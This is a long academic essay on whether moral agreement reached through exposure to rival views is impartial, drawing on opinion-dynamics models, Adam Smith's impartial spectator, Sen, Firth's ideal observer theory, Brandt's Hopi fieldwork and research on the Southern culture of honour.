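Agreement also depends on the weights not falling too quickly. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, show what can happen when people harden their positions. Suppose the villager never changes his view, and the preacher gives it a weight of 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. The preacher still ends up at the villager's view. If the weights fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, he ends up halfway between his original view and the villager's.

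Hegselmann and Krause describe another variant, due to Friedkin and Johnsen, in which people keep some attachment to the view they started with. If the villager and the preacher each give their opening view a tenth of the weight in every round, and divide the rest as in the original case, their views settle at about 0.80 and 0.59. This variant is probably closer to how upbringing works, since most people go on living among those who taught them. In it, people with such attachments reach full agreement only if they agreed to begin with.

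### Whether rational people have to average

Some philosophers have claimed that people who respect each other's judgement are irrational if they do not average their opinions. *Rational consensus in science and society* (Lehrer and Wagner, 1981) made the main case for this. As Martini and colleagues report it, refusing to average amounts to giving everyone else's opinion a weight of zero, which is inconsistent unless the person thinks everyone else is worthless as a judge.

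Lehrer had already used similar reasoning, in a passage quoted in *Is Rational Disagreement Possible?*, to explain why people should keep averaging after the first round. Anyone who stops while others still disagree is assuming that they have no chance of being mistaken, which he called "individual dogmatism". He also thought people should keep their weights constant until they learn something new about each other's reliability. As Kelly (2006) summarizes the conclusion, people with the same information and even minimal respect for each other cannot rationally disagree. If that were right, the argument from exposure would have the agreement it requires, provided that the challengers respected one another.

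The reasoning does identify a real tension, since it is odd for the preacher to stay at 0.3 if he trusts the villager's judgement about such matters and the villager says 0.9. He could resolve this by trusting the villager less, but the model only lets him change his figure. Martini and colleagues also think the argument begs the question. Only someone who already accepts that respecting other people means averaging with them has to describe a refusal to average as a weight of zero. The port resident might take the missionary very seriously, ask for his reasons, find them bad and keep her view.

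Repeating the procedure raises another problem, because it counts the same evidence many times. After the first round, people learn only that others have changed their views, which seems to show how easily those others are influenced, not what anyone owes to strangers. Bradley describes an exception. If Ann knows that Bob knows whether Cara is reliable, and then sees Bob move towards Cara's view, she learns that Cara is worth listening to and has a reason to revise again. But that reason depends on what Ann knows about Bob, and it does not justify applying the same weights in every round. Bradley judges the model unsatisfactory as an account of rational belief revision.

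There is also no obvious reason to use the ordinary average. Martini and colleagues point out that people could use a weighted geometric average, in which they raise each view to the power of its weight and multiply the results. In the original case, both men would then reach 0 in a single round and reserve nothing for relatives, because any product that includes 0 is 0. If they had instead described their views by how much to divide equally, the villager would have started at 0 and the preacher at 1, and the same method would have given everything to relatives. Lehrer and Wagner offered a theorem supporting the ordinary average, but Martini and colleagues reply that formal properties cannot settle the matter until someone explains what the weights mean.

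It is hard to find a satisfactory explanation of the weights. If they measure expertise, they are a poor guide, because research on expert judgement mostly finds no positive correlation between how expert people seem and how well they perform. In *A Pragmatic Argument against Equal Weighting*, Nissan-Rozen and Spectre propose a minimal requirement that they argue averaging cannot meet. If someone gives a rational and sympathetic person's judgement at least as much weight as his own, he should be willing, for a payment, to let that person decide for him whether to take a favourable bet.

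Martini and colleagues still defend averaging for disagreements in which there is no fact to get right. They count ethical disagreements among these, though they invite readers who think there are moral facts to substitute other examples. The weights then measure how much a person cares about what others want, or wants to agree with them. When friends are choosing a restaurant and one keeps insisting on Thai food, the others learn from her stubbornness how much it matters to her, and they can reasonably give her preference more weight.

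This does not carry over well to relatives and strangers. Martini and colleagues allow weights to reflect personal and family closeness. Suppose a villager, his cousin and a stranger are discussing how much more a cousin matters than a stranger. The villager is undecided at 0.5, the cousin is at 1 and the stranger is at 0. The villager gives his own opinion half the weight. If he splits the rest equally between the other two, he stays at 0.5 after one round. If he gives the cousin 0.4 and the stranger 0.1 because the cousin is family, he moves to 0.65. His weights already contain an answer to the question they are discussing.

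Stubbornness is also harder to excuse here. Martini and colleagues admit that a friend may hold out because she doesn't care what the others want, but they think this doesn't affect whether the procedure is rational, as long as nobody's fundamental values are at stake. In moral disputes, those values often are at stake. A rich man who won't move from 1 because he doesn't care about strangers would have as much influence as someone who had agonised over the question.

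Their defence also assumes that the group shares the goal of reaching agreement. That is reasonable for a dinner party, but it makes the agreement weaker evidence of what is true. *Social Consensus and Rational Agnoiology*, which discusses when to defer to experts, holds that experts' consensus is relevant to the truth only if they were not seeking agreement.

### Listening only to people who nearly agree

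So far we have assumed that the villager and the preacher listen to each other. Hegselmann and Krause's own model, which they call bounded confidence, drops this assumption. In it, a person gives equal weight to all views within a fixed distance of hers, including her own, and ignores the rest. Because views shift, the people she listens to can change from one round to the next. By the lecture's own account, the evidence for this picture is anecdotal, such as people choosing newspapers that match their politics.

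In one example, the preacher starts at 0, a missionary at 0.2, a merchant at 0.4 and the villager at 1, and everyone ignores views more than 0.25 away from their own. In the first round, the preacher hears only the missionary and moves to 0.1, the missionary hears both neighbours and stays at 0.2, and the merchant moves to 0.3. These three are now close enough to hear each other, and in the second round they all reach 0.2. They can truthfully say that they have answered everyone they took seriously and now agree, but they have ignored the villager, who has heard nobody and is still at 1.

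Everyone in this example has the same threshold, so the result would be the same if they exchanged views with one another. That result still favours some doctrines over others. The preacher's view helped to shape the final one because it was close to the missionary's, but the villager's was too far from everyone else's to influence them.

A defender of the argument from exposure could answer that the villager was left out because the group was too small. Hegselmann and Krause's simulations give this some support. They started 625 people at random points between 0 and 1. In single runs, a threshold of 0.01 left 38 different views, 0.15 left two camps, and 0.25 brought everyone to the same view. With enough people in between, someone at 1 can come to agree with someone at 0 without ever listening to anyone that far away.

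But adding people can also prevent agreement. Suppose four people start at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, again with a threshold of 0.25. They reach agreement at 0.3 after four rounds. Now add two more people at 0 and two more at 0.6. The newcomers bring no new doctrines, so each doctrine is still within 0.25 of its nearest neighbour. In the first round, however, the person at 0.2 moves to 0.12, towards the three at 0, and the person at 0.4 moves to 0.48, towards the three at 0.6. These two are now too far apart to influence each other, and the group settles into two camps, at about 0.07 and 0.53. Hegselmann and Krause prove that such a split is permanent in their model when everyone has the same threshold in both directions.

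They also found that when people listen further in one direction than in the other, the agreed view moves in the favoured direction. The preacher, the missionary and the merchant, taken alone, agreed on 0.2 when they listened up to 0.25 either side of their own views. If custom in the port makes people readier to hear that they reserve too much for relatives than that they reserve too little, they might listen up to 0.25 below their own view but only 0.12 above it. They would still agree, but at about 0.07. For agreement to be impartial here, people would have to listen to views far from their own, and equally far in both directions. Readiness to listen, however, is one of the things that the argument from milieu attributes to culture.

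### Where the reasons went

These models leave out the reasons people give each other. In the averaging model, the merchant's question about the second cousin and the starving widow would appear only as a number with a weight attached. A villager who moves from 1 to 0.75 because the preacher has shown him that strangers do not waste what they receive looks the same as one who moves because he is tired of arguing.

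This also limits what people in the models can agree on. Averages never fall outside the range of the opening views, and elimination can only leave rules that were on the list at the start. Real arguments can end in proposals that nobody brought to them. The villager and the preacher might set up a common fund that covers relatives and strangers alike when harvests fail. If the villager put relatives first because they were his only insurance, he might no longer need that rule. The herder's view that nobody may put a price on water can't be placed on the scale either, because it isn't about how to divide money.

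In one extension of the bounded-confidence model, as the lecture describes it, each person also moves part of the way towards the true answer in every round. With even a slight pull towards the truth, the villager would eventually join the others without listening to any of them. The philosopher Igor Douven used this model to compare communities. The lecture reports that communities whose members gave more weight to one another's opinions ended up more accurate, while those whose members gave more weight to the truth were faster. But whoever builds the model has to supply the true answer and its effect on everyone's opinion. Applying the model to morality would therefore mean assuming that moral facts have a regular effect on inquirers, which Peirce's remedy requires but nobody has shown.

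*Should We Aim for Consensus?* argues that a scientific conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation rather than from unanimity, and that a minority the others cannot dismiss improves that quality. A defender of the argument from exposure could say the same about morality, which would be close to Mill's position. But the defender would then have to give up the requirement that a conclusion be acceptable to every challenger, and would need a standard for good defences that does not simply come from the port. Putting reasons back into the models would require deciding how far the merchant's question about the widow should change each listener's view, and the village and the port may well disagree about that.

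## Whether a conscience formed by society can judge that society

How much the merchant's question about the widow moves the port resident depends on her sense of what matters, which most people would call her conscience. Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people acquire a conscience by learning to see themselves as others see them. If he was right, it is unclear how people could use their conscience to condemn the customs of those they learned it from. If they could not, the argument from exposure would have a problem, because someone who weighs every objection by local custom could answer twenty challengers without questioning the custom.

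### Smith's impartial spectator

Smith began with sympathy, a word he used for sharing any feeling of another person, pleasant or painful. A spectator imagines what she would feel in someone else's situation. If that matches the feeling that person shows, she approves of it; otherwise she disapproves. Richardson (2021), in *Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism*, gives the example of a grown man crying over spilt milk. Someone who imagines having spilt it feels a little annoyance but no despair, so she thinks his grief improper.

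People first judge others in this way, and then find that others are judging them. Smith thought a person who grew up alone could no more judge his character than his face, because he would have no mirror for either. Other people provide the mirror, since their expressions and behaviour show him which of his reactions they share. He can then judge himself by dividing himself into a spectator who judges and an agent who acts.

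Real spectators are unreliable, because they often lack information and favour themselves and their friends. This would not trouble someone who only wanted praise, but Smith held that people also want to deserve it. He thought a woman who wears make-up could take little pride in compliments on her complexion, and a man who has bribed the judges learns nothing from their verdict about whether he was in the right. So people imagine a spectator who knows the facts and has no stake in the matter, and ask themselves what he would approve of. Smith called this figure the impartial spectator and identified it with conscience. He warned that selfish passions can distort the judgments of conscience even when a real impartial spectator is nearby.

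People with a conscience still care about public opinion. Smith held that the less certain we are of our own judgement, the more other people's agreement matters to us. The playwright Racine decided to stop writing for the stage after the public received his *Phèdre* coolly. The two greatest mathematicians Smith had known never seemed uneasy when the public ignored their work, because a mathematician can be certain of a proof. The villager's question about relatives and strangers is closer to judging a play than to checking a proof, because the answer is less certain. If Smith was right, people rely most on their neighbours' approval when a moral question is most doubtful, which is also when they most need an independent judge.

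### The abandoned infants of Athens

Smith knew that a person's neighbours could all be wrong, and he devoted a part of the book to custom. He observed that a suit without a hip button looks wrong because we are used to seeing one there. People recognise fashions in clothes as fashions because they live through several, but buildings and poems last much longer than clothes. Few people know the arts of distant ages and nations well enough to judge impartially between those and their own, so most suppose that their local rules rest on reason and nature.

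He thought moral feelings were harder to distort, and that no custom would ever reconcile people to Nero's conduct. He thought much of the variation between societies was harmless, or even suited to their circumstances. For example, a degree of politeness that Russians might think effeminate would be rude at the French court. But he also thought custom could lead people to accept particular practices that "shock the plainest principles of right and wrong".

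Smith's worst example was the abandonment of newborn infants. Almost all the Greek states, including Athens, allowed parents to leave a child to hunger or wild animals if raising it was inconvenient. Smith supposed that the practice began when people were so poor that a parent often could not feed both himself and a child, and he thought it more pardonable in those conditions. But the practice outlasted the poverty, and in the later ages of Greece parents did it for some remote advantage or for convenience. Long habit kept them from seeing how terrible it was. According to Smith, philosophers were no better, since Aristotle thought magistrates should often encourage the practice and Plato, for all his love of mankind, nowhere condemned it.

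Greek infanticide is a problem for the argument that exposure to conflicting doctrines makes moral reasoning impartial. Athens was a port full of foreigners, and Plato and Aristotle spent their lives answering rival doctrines. Their skill in argument may even have helped the custom survive. When extreme poverty no longer excused it, philosophers defended it with what Smith called "far-fetched considerations of public utility". Few of their challengers would have raised the matter, since the infants could not object and nearly every other Greek state did the same.

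An Athenian, however, could have known both of the things Smith pointed out, that an infant's helplessness moves even an enemy to compassion and that the need which once excused the practice had passed. An Athenian would have needed no foreign doctrine to notice that the custom had lost its original excuse, just as the villager could ask why relatives should still come first if harvests stopped failing.

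Outsiders may notice this more easily, but they can have the same blind spot. Smith wrote that Europeans were astonished at North American peoples who squeezed their children's heads between boards until the heads were almost square. Yet these Europeans, he said, did not consider that European women had spent nearly a century squeezing their own bodies into a similar shape, although the practice was known to cause disease.

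Smith did condemn one custom of his own society, the slave trade, writing that it had subjected "nations of heroes" to the refuse of Europe's jails. Yet though he had rejected one local prejudice about Africans, he kept another. In the same chapter he asserted that "savages" in Asia, Africa and America were habitual deceivers, and claimed that everyone who had dealt with them agreed.

### Open and closed impartiality

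In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguishes closed impartiality, in which only members of a group judge its arrangements, from open impartiality, in which outsiders may judge them too. He believes that Smith's spectator can provide the open impartiality that modern theories of justice lack. Villagers who have no stake in an inheritance dispute and settle it by village law are impartial in the closed sense. They move towards open impartiality if they also ask the preacher and the inland herders what they think of the law.

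Sen's main target is the American political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Rawls called this imagined situation the original position and described the people in it as behind a veil of ignorance. Since they do not know whether they are rich or poor, they cannot favour themselves. But they all belong to one society, and the procedure does not require them to consult anyone outside it.

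One of Sen's charges is procedural parochialism. The veil removes each member's bias towards herself, but it is not designed to remove biases that all members share. openDemocracy's *Amartya Sen and idea of justice* notes that Sen accepts the veil as useful for excluding vested interests, but thinks it leaves the group's values without open scrutiny. A follower of Rawls could reply that people behind the veil do not know their own moral and religious convictions either. But whoever imagines these people and decides what they would find reasonable still has all her convictions. If everyone in the port assumes that anything may be sold, a port resident who imagines the original position will probably assume it too.

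Sen also charges Rawls with exclusionary neglect, which means giving people outside the group no voice in decisions that affect them. The port's residents might agree, on terms fair to all of them, to dam a river that the herders drink from. Sen's remaining charge, inclusionary incoherence, concerns decisions that change who belongs to the group. If two policies would lead to different people being born in the port, nobody can say whose agreement is needed until one is chosen. In *Against Sen Against Rawls on Justice*, Riley traces this objection to Derek Parfit's work on choices that determine which people will exist.

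Neglect and parochialism call for different kinds of outsider. The herders should have a say about the dam because they need the water. A traveller with no stake in the river could still help the port by asking why its residents think they are entitled to sell water.

Sen thinks distant observers can help a society assess its own practices. His examples include the Taliban's stoning of women for adultery, sex-selective abortion in parts of Asia and the death penalty in the United States. He argues that Smith's spectator makes such scrutiny possible because it can consider how people far away, as well as neighbours, understand a matter. He cites Smith's criticism of the Greeks in support.

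In *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (Theoria, 2025), Benjamin Elmore defends Rawls, arguing that Sen considers the original position apart from the rest of the theory. Rawls also relied on public reason, which is roughly the practice of justifying basic political decisions to fellow citizens in terms they could accept, and on reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgements until they fit together. Elmore concludes that these leave plenty of room for open impartiality. He is partly right, since a citizen could test her principles against a foreigner's objections. But allowing her to consider those objections does not require her to do so, and public reason is addressed to fellow citizens.

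### Whether Smith's spectator is open

Golemboski (2018), in *The impartiality of Smith's spectator*, accepts Sen's complaint about Rawls but denies that Smith's spectator does any better. He imagines a slave in Virginia before the Civil War who refuses to work, and an owner who punishes him. A Virginian with no stake in the matter could easily have sided with the owner, because he took slavery for granted. Most observers today would say the owner was wrong to keep a slave at all. Impartial judges are supposed to ignore irrelevant considerations, but these two observers disagree about whether the established custom of slavery is relevant. A Virginian who formed his imagined spectator from his neighbours' reactions would probably have sided with the owner too.

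Golemboski also thinks the case of the infants counts against Sen. If the spectator let people see their society from outside, some Greek philosophers should have been able to use it. Yet Smith used the case to show that custom had misled even them, and the correct judgement came from an outsider. Fraser (2012), in *Distant voices*, also doubts that the spectator is effective against real moral problems such as infanticide. He argues that Sen brings in distant voices without giving people enough common ground to challenge entrenched beliefs, so rival beliefs might persist side by side.

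Golemboski points out that Smith could not have defended the spectator by claiming that whatever the spectator approves of is right, because Smith distinguished exact propriety from the standard that most people actually reach. If the spectator's approval made things right, the Athenians' spectator would have made no mistake. Society can also give people a distorted view of their conduct, and that view does not determine whether the conduct is right.

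People may also be able to criticise their society by its own standards, as the Muslims who appealed to England's blasphemy laws did. Golemboski objects that such criticism cannot reach injustices deeply embedded in a society's culture. It may reach further than he allows, because if Smith was right that infants move even an enemy to compassion, the Athenians who left infants to die already had a feeling that counted against the practice.

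By Golemboski's account, the political theorist Fonna Forman-Barzilai objects that people who describe Smith's spectator as both a product of society and a critic of it have not explained where he gets the means to criticise. She suggests that Smith's own answer was theological. Smith called the spectator a demigod, partly mortal and partly immortal, and she takes this to mean that conscience can receive divine insight. Golemboski replies that a person with access to God's judgement does not need to imagine a spectator's judgement.

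Without divine help, a spectator has to rely on sympathy, which is harder to extend to people from other cultures. Smith noted that visitors from more reserved nations could not enter into the passionate behaviour of the French and Italians, such as a young French nobleman weeping before the whole court because he has been refused a regiment. He also thought that people must be somewhat at ease themselves before they can feel much for others. If so, the villagers, being hungrier than people in the port, may have less sympathy for strangers, whatever doctrines they have met. Even a willing spectator can misread people. When the port resident imagines herself as the herder who refuses to sell water, she may imagine holding out for a better price, because that is what she would do.

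### Learning other moralities

Golemboski proposes amending Smith's theory. People absorb their own society's norms automatically, but he thinks a morally mature person should also seek out other moral outlooks, past and present, and learn to use them in her judgements. She should also be able to recognise when a custom is itself in question. An American disputing her tax bill has no use for European views about the welfare state, but they become relevant when she asks whether American tax policy is just.

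This is close to the argument from exposure, but Golemboski claims less for it. He thinks that considering other outlooks improves a person's chances of noticing her partiality towards familiar norms. He admits that it is less likely to help when many cultures share the same injustice, as the Greek states did by Smith's account. An Athenian who studied all the neighbouring states would have found that almost all of them allowed parents to abandon infants.

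The amendment concedes part of the argument from milieu. Golemboski notes that Western liberal societies are so diverse that their members can find many outlooks without leaving home, whereas the villager has met only one preacher. Reading about the past could make up some of the difference, but only for people who have books and time to read them. A person also has to learn somewhere that studying foreign moralities is admirable rather than disloyal. So her milieu affects which doctrines she meets, and probably how she assesses them and how readily she gives up her own doctrines.

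Even if only some societies expose a person to many moralities, her conclusions may do more than reflect her society. Only some societies have had telescopes, but Jupiter has moons whatever a society believes. For the comparison to hold, we would need a reason, other than liking her conclusions, to think that knowing many moralities improves a person's judgement.

The philosopher David Thunder, whose criticism Richardson reports, doubts that knowing many moralities is enough to judge one's own society. Someone in a deeply racist society might also have absorbed the standards of an egalitarian one, but unless she can already tell good standards from bad ones, she cannot know which to criticise. Golemboski could answer that this person at least knows her society's view is not the only one. That might make her less confident in it, but as with Peirce's doubter, it would not show her what to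 believe instead.

### Learning from outsiders

Richardson argues that Smith's account does not need amending, because people keep forming their consciences throughout their lives. When two people with different standards meet, each wants to win the other's sympathy and to deserve praise, so both have a motive to revise their standards. Richardson thinks they can combine what they learn into a single standard instead of keeping several. He cites Smith's description of a wise and virtuous man who corrects some blemish every day and knows he will never reach perfection.

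The outsider can be a member of the same society. Following Thunder, Richardson points out that no society has one agreed interpretation of its values. Children have to piece together a standard from inconsistent examples, and two children in the same community may do it differently. Slave societies had critics among their own members. The villager may have a neighbour who has always shared her grain with strangers, and he could learn from her without ever meeting the preacher.

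The desire for sympathy can also make people's standards worse. An egalitarian who settles among slaveholders will want their approval too, and may come to find slavery tolerable. Whose standards change may depend on who is in the majority, since a lone newcomer hears many residents' views while they hear only his. Wanting to deserve praise could protect him, but he learned what deserves praise partly by admiring other people, and most of the people he now meets admire slaveholders.

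Richardson discusses two other writers who give reasons for doubt. Gilbert Harman argued that an impartial spectator who wants others to sympathise with him will adjust his reactions to what he expects them to accept, which he will infer from conventional behaviour. Samuel Fleischacker thought that better information about Africans might have led some Americans to abandon their prejudices, especially if they had also tried to imagine themselves in the Africans' place. But he warned that prejudiced people can interpret even evidence of a group's virtues as a sign of its vices. A villager who hears that strangers share their food freely might conclude that they are wasteful.

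Richardson accepts that socialising with outsiders guarantees nothing. He concedes that the conscience of someone formed entirely by a slave society might demand that slaves obey their masters, and he thinks this accurately describes how many people have judged. The description is realistic, but it does not explain what makes such a judgement wrong.

### Ben-Moshe's universal spectator

In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe uses Smith to answer that question with a version of the ideal observer. Roderick Firth's ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and resembles God, and Ben-Moshe thinks it is unclear how people could find out what such a judge would feel or why that should motivate them. He calls his own theory modest because ordinary people can construct the judge's standpoint from their dealings with one another.

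Ben-Moshe distinguishes two spectators. The societal impartial spectator knows the facts and restrains his self-interest, but he shares his society's biases, including its view of who counts. In a slave society, he might judge fairly between slaveholders while ignoring the slaves. The universal impartial spectator represents no particular society and considers everyone an action affects. Ben-Moshe lets societies keep their own standards on matters such as politeness and thrift, but his universal spectator would prohibit slavery and genocide everywhere.

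Ben-Moshe describes how a slaveholder might get from one standpoint to the other. He learns more about the people he has enslaved and imagines himself in their situation. His idea of impartiality then begins to include their interests, which makes it easier to imagine being one of them and seeing the situation as they do. Finally, he regards their interests and perspectives as equal to his own. The port resident could correct her mistake about the herder in the same way, by imagining the refusal from his point of view instead of asking what she would want in his place.

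Ben-Moshe's historical example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton answered people who called Africans savages by saying that he had often slept in their towns with only a mat for a door, as safely as behind strong locks in London. He also asked his readers to consider the point of view of the captives, many of whom had never seen the sea and feared that their buyers meant to eat them.

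Ben-Moshe does not claim that Newton's case shows someone reaching the universal standpoint, and he allows that Newton's conversion to Christianity in 1748 may explain part of the change. The essay came forty years later. Newton had also slept in those African towns in a house full of goods for trade, so he apparently acquired at least some of his knowledge of Africans while doing business there. Contact and information may have helped to change his mind, but they do not seem to have done so quickly.

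The Athenian infants are a harder case for Ben-Moshe than the slaves. The universal spectator would have to consider them, since infanticide affects them more than anyone. But Athenian parents already knew what infants were like, so it is unclear what further information would have started the process he describes. They also could not imagine a newborn's perspective the way Newton imagined a captive's.

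A critic might also object that Ben-Moshe assumes what he needs to prove by making his judge impartial from the start. He admits assuming that people associate morality with impartiality, but he leaves open who the impartiality covers. Even a slaveholder agrees that a dispute between two slaveholders calls for an impartial judge. Ben-Moshe thinks people can gradually extend this modest commitment to everyone.

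This is a good reply to a slaveholder who leaves slaves out because he is misinformed about them. It is less effective against the villager, who knows that the stranger is a person and can imagine his hunger, but denies that he owes the stranger as much as his cousin. It is unclear what the universal spectator would require of him. If the spectator only requires him to take everyone's interests and point of view into account, he may have done so already, and he can keep "relatives first" as a local virtue. If the spectator requires him to give the stranger's interests the same weight as his cousin's, he has to abandon his doctrine. But then the theory assumes a demanding impartiality between persons, which the villager need not have accepted to be fair to everyone in his own village.

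## Ideal observers and complete reflection

Ben-Moshe constructed his judge from the dealings of ordinary people. Other philosophers have instead asked what a reasoner with none of the usual human limits would conclude. The villager and the port resident have incomplete information, find it hard to imagine lives unlike their own, and have relatives who want the money. If they would agree about cousins and strangers without these limits, their cultures had divided them only by hiding facts or encouraging bias, and answering twenty challengers might be a fair substitute for knowing everything. If they would still disagree, more challengers would not help.

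### Firth's ideal observer

The American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that when people call an act wrong, they mean that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with disapproval. He gave this observer six traits:

- He is omniscient about non-moral facts. Firth left out moral facts because it would be circular to define wrongness by the reactions of someone who already knows what is wrong.
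- He is "omnipercipient", which means that he can imagine any situation as vividly as if he were in it.
- He is disinterested, so he wants nothing for any particular person, including himself.
- He is dispassionate, so he feels no jealousy, personal love or other emotion directed at a particular individual.
- He is consistent.
- In all other respects he is normal, or "otherwise human", as Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, puts it.

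With the first five traits, the villager would know whether strangers waste what they receive, feel a widow's hunger as sharply as his cousin's, and have no special attachment to his cousin. But he might not give up "relatives first". An observer who is impartial between persons need not demand the same impartiality of everyone else, and can approve when other people favour their own families. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, credits this point to Cynthia Stark.

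Culture can again influence the observer through the sixth trait, normality. Knowing that a stranger is hungry is not enough to make the observer approve or disapprove of a man who feeds his cousin instead. The observer also needs a disposition to react to what he knows, and normal people acquire many of their dispositions while growing up. Firth could restrict "normal" to what all human beings share. But an observer without any of the dispositions that vary between the village and the port may have no definite reaction to the question that divides them.

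Firth considered making his observer loving and compassionate but decided against it, because he thought these virtues help a judge only because they go with knowledge and disinterestedness, which the observer already has. Campbell does make his observer benevolent, as well as properly informed and rational, and otherwise gives it the simplest psychology that could support those traits. This leaves little room for the influence of a village upbringing. However, Campbell defines benevolence as impartial care for the welfare of conscious creatures, and he says openly that his theory leads to a form of utilitarianism. The villager could fairly object that Campbell settled the dispute by choosing this kind of judge.

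### When two observers disagree

The American philosopher Richard Brandt admired much in Firth's theory. Kawall quotes him as saying that, among other merits, it explains why people value the advice of knowledgeable and impartial friends, and why they reject their own opinions when they later trace them to self-interest. But Brandt objected in 1955 that two people could have all of Firth's traits and still react differently to the same act.

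Firth published a reply that year, but his earlier definition already commits him to an answer. It holds that an act is wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove of it, and right only if every ideal observer would approve. If one observer approves of putting a cousin first and another disapproves, the act is neither right nor wrong, and the villager and the preacher would both be mistaken. The philosopher Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe cites, described a less drastic possibility, in which ideal observers agree about some moral issues but not others, so only some moral questions have an objective answer.

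Firth could have avoided this result by letting each speaker refer to ideal observers from their own culture. The villager and the preacher might then both be right, but they would no longer be disagreeing. Firth wanted what he called an absolutist theory, in which moral words mean the same thing for every speaker. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory by arguing that it makes sense of real disagreement. It does, but two people can really disagree about what every ideal observer would feel and both be wrong.

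Since nobody can ask an ideal observer anything, people have to predict his reactions. Kawall thinks they often can, just as they can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. He recommends studying moral exemplars such as Dorothy Day, who opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. Exemplars are well informed and compassionate, so their reactions should be a good guide. But people first have to recognise an exemplar. People in the port might nominate a merchant who feeds strangers, and people in the village a man who ruined himself to save his brothers. Kawall also considers an observer who is virtuous as well as omniscient, but concedes that this version needs an independent account of the virtues, in which the villager would include loyalty to kin.

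### Brandt's fieldwork among the Hopi

Brandt wanted evidence that people can agree on the facts and still make different moral judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, the anthropology of his day seldom provided it, because ethnographers did not say how much of a moral difference came from different beliefs about religion or the natural world. So he did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest and published the results in 1954.

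Brandt's best-known case concerned Hopi children, who sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. "Nobody objects to this", one informant told him. Brandt expected many other Americans to object, so he looked for a factual belief that would account for the difference. His informants did not think that animals were incapable of pain or that an afterlife would compensate the birds. He concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude".

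If Brandt was right, telling a Hopi observer that the bird is in pain would not change his judgment, since he already knows it. Firth could answer that knowing about pain isn't the same as imagining it vividly. Brandt's interviews established what people believed but could hardly establish how vividly they imagined the bird's suffering. Brandt's white contemporaries probably didn't imagine such suffering any better, since some who were disturbed by a bird tied to a string would have willingly shot quail. The two groups may have differed partly in which kinds of suffering they had learned from custom to notice.

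The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objected to the inference on different grounds. She argued that a practice has a meaning specific to its setting, so outsiders can't be sure they are judging the same thing as the participants. What looked to Brandt like tormenting an animal may have been something else to a Hopi parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that careful observation and interviewing can overcome this difficulty, and that if they can't, nobody can cite fieldwork as evidence of moral agreement between cultures either. That seems fair, but it does little to help Brandt, who needed the fieldwork as evidence.

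"The Hopi attitude" may also not have been a single attitude. Some philosophers think that moral outlooks vary as much within cultures as between them, and ancient China is a good example. An early passage of the *Analects* of Confucius suggests that respect for parents and elders is the root of goodness. The later *Mozi* attacks the Confucians for this and argues for equal concern for everyone's parents. This dispute within one civilisation is very nearly the one between the villager and the preacher. Perhaps some Hopi whom Brandt never met disliked what the children did.

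This would weaken the argument from milieu somewhat, because a culture that contains both doctrines does not determine which one its members hold. Still, two cultures with the same range of opinions can differ in how many people hold each and in which ones the law enforces. Variation within cultures also doesn't help Firth's theory, which requires all ideal observers to agree. A fully informed Confucian and a fully informed follower of Mozi who still disagreed would be as much of a problem for it as Brandt's Hopi.

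### Honour in the American South

In 2008 the philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias renewed Brandt's argument with psychological research on what anthropologists call a culture of honour. In such a culture, a man who lets an insult pass shows that others can push him around, so he must make the offender retract it or suffer for it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen traced this culture among white southerners in the United States to settlers from the borderlands of Britain, who lived by herding. Thieves can drive off a herd in a night, and where the law is weak, a reputation for violence helps to deter them. Nisbett and Cohen argue that the attitude persisted after people stopped living by herding.

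In one field experiment, Nisbett and Cohen wrote to hundreds of employers in the name of a hardworking 27-year-old from Michigan with a criminal record. Some letters said he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Others said he had killed a man who announced to a bar that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, laughed at the applicant and challenged him to step outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 112 employers answered. Southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief. One southern employer called the killing "just an unfortunate incident". *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor* reports that employers in the West were similarly understanding towards the killer.

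In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues studied white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. As a student walked down a narrow hallway, a man working for the experimenters slammed a file drawer, bumped into him and called him an "asshole". Students in a control group walked down the same hallway undisturbed. In the first experiment, 83 students then completed a story in which a man at a party sees an acquaintance trying to kiss his fiancée. In the second, 173 students gave saliva samples. The experimenters told them the samples were for measuring blood sugar, but actually measured cortisol, which rises with stress, and testosterone, which is associated with aggression and dominance.

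| | Southern, insulted | Southern, not insulted | Northern, insulted | Northern, not insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with violence or a threat of it | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Average rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Average rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

The effect was specific. Insulted southerners were no more likely to turn the letters "_ight" into "fight", to see anger in photographs of faces or to invent violence in a story about an ambulance. A public insult had no clearly greater effect than a private one, although the researchers had predicted it would. The students came from well-off families, and the southerners among them had chosen to study in the North, so Cohen and colleagues suspect that a more typical sample would have shown a larger regional difference.

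A rise in cortisol is not a moral judgement, since a southerner may feel furious and still think it would be wrong to hit anyone. Surveys that Cohen and colleagues summarise are more relevant. Southern white men were no more likely than others to endorse violence in general, but they were more likely to approve of a man punching a drunk who had bumped into him and his wife. The philosopher Ben Fraser and the psychologist Marc Hauser deny that this is a real moral disagreement, because they think the data show only that northerners disapprove of such violence more strongly.

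People who think moral questions have objective answers usually try to show that such differences would disappear under better conditions. Doris and Plakias call these attempts "defusing explanations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers three of them and finds none convincing for the culture of honour.

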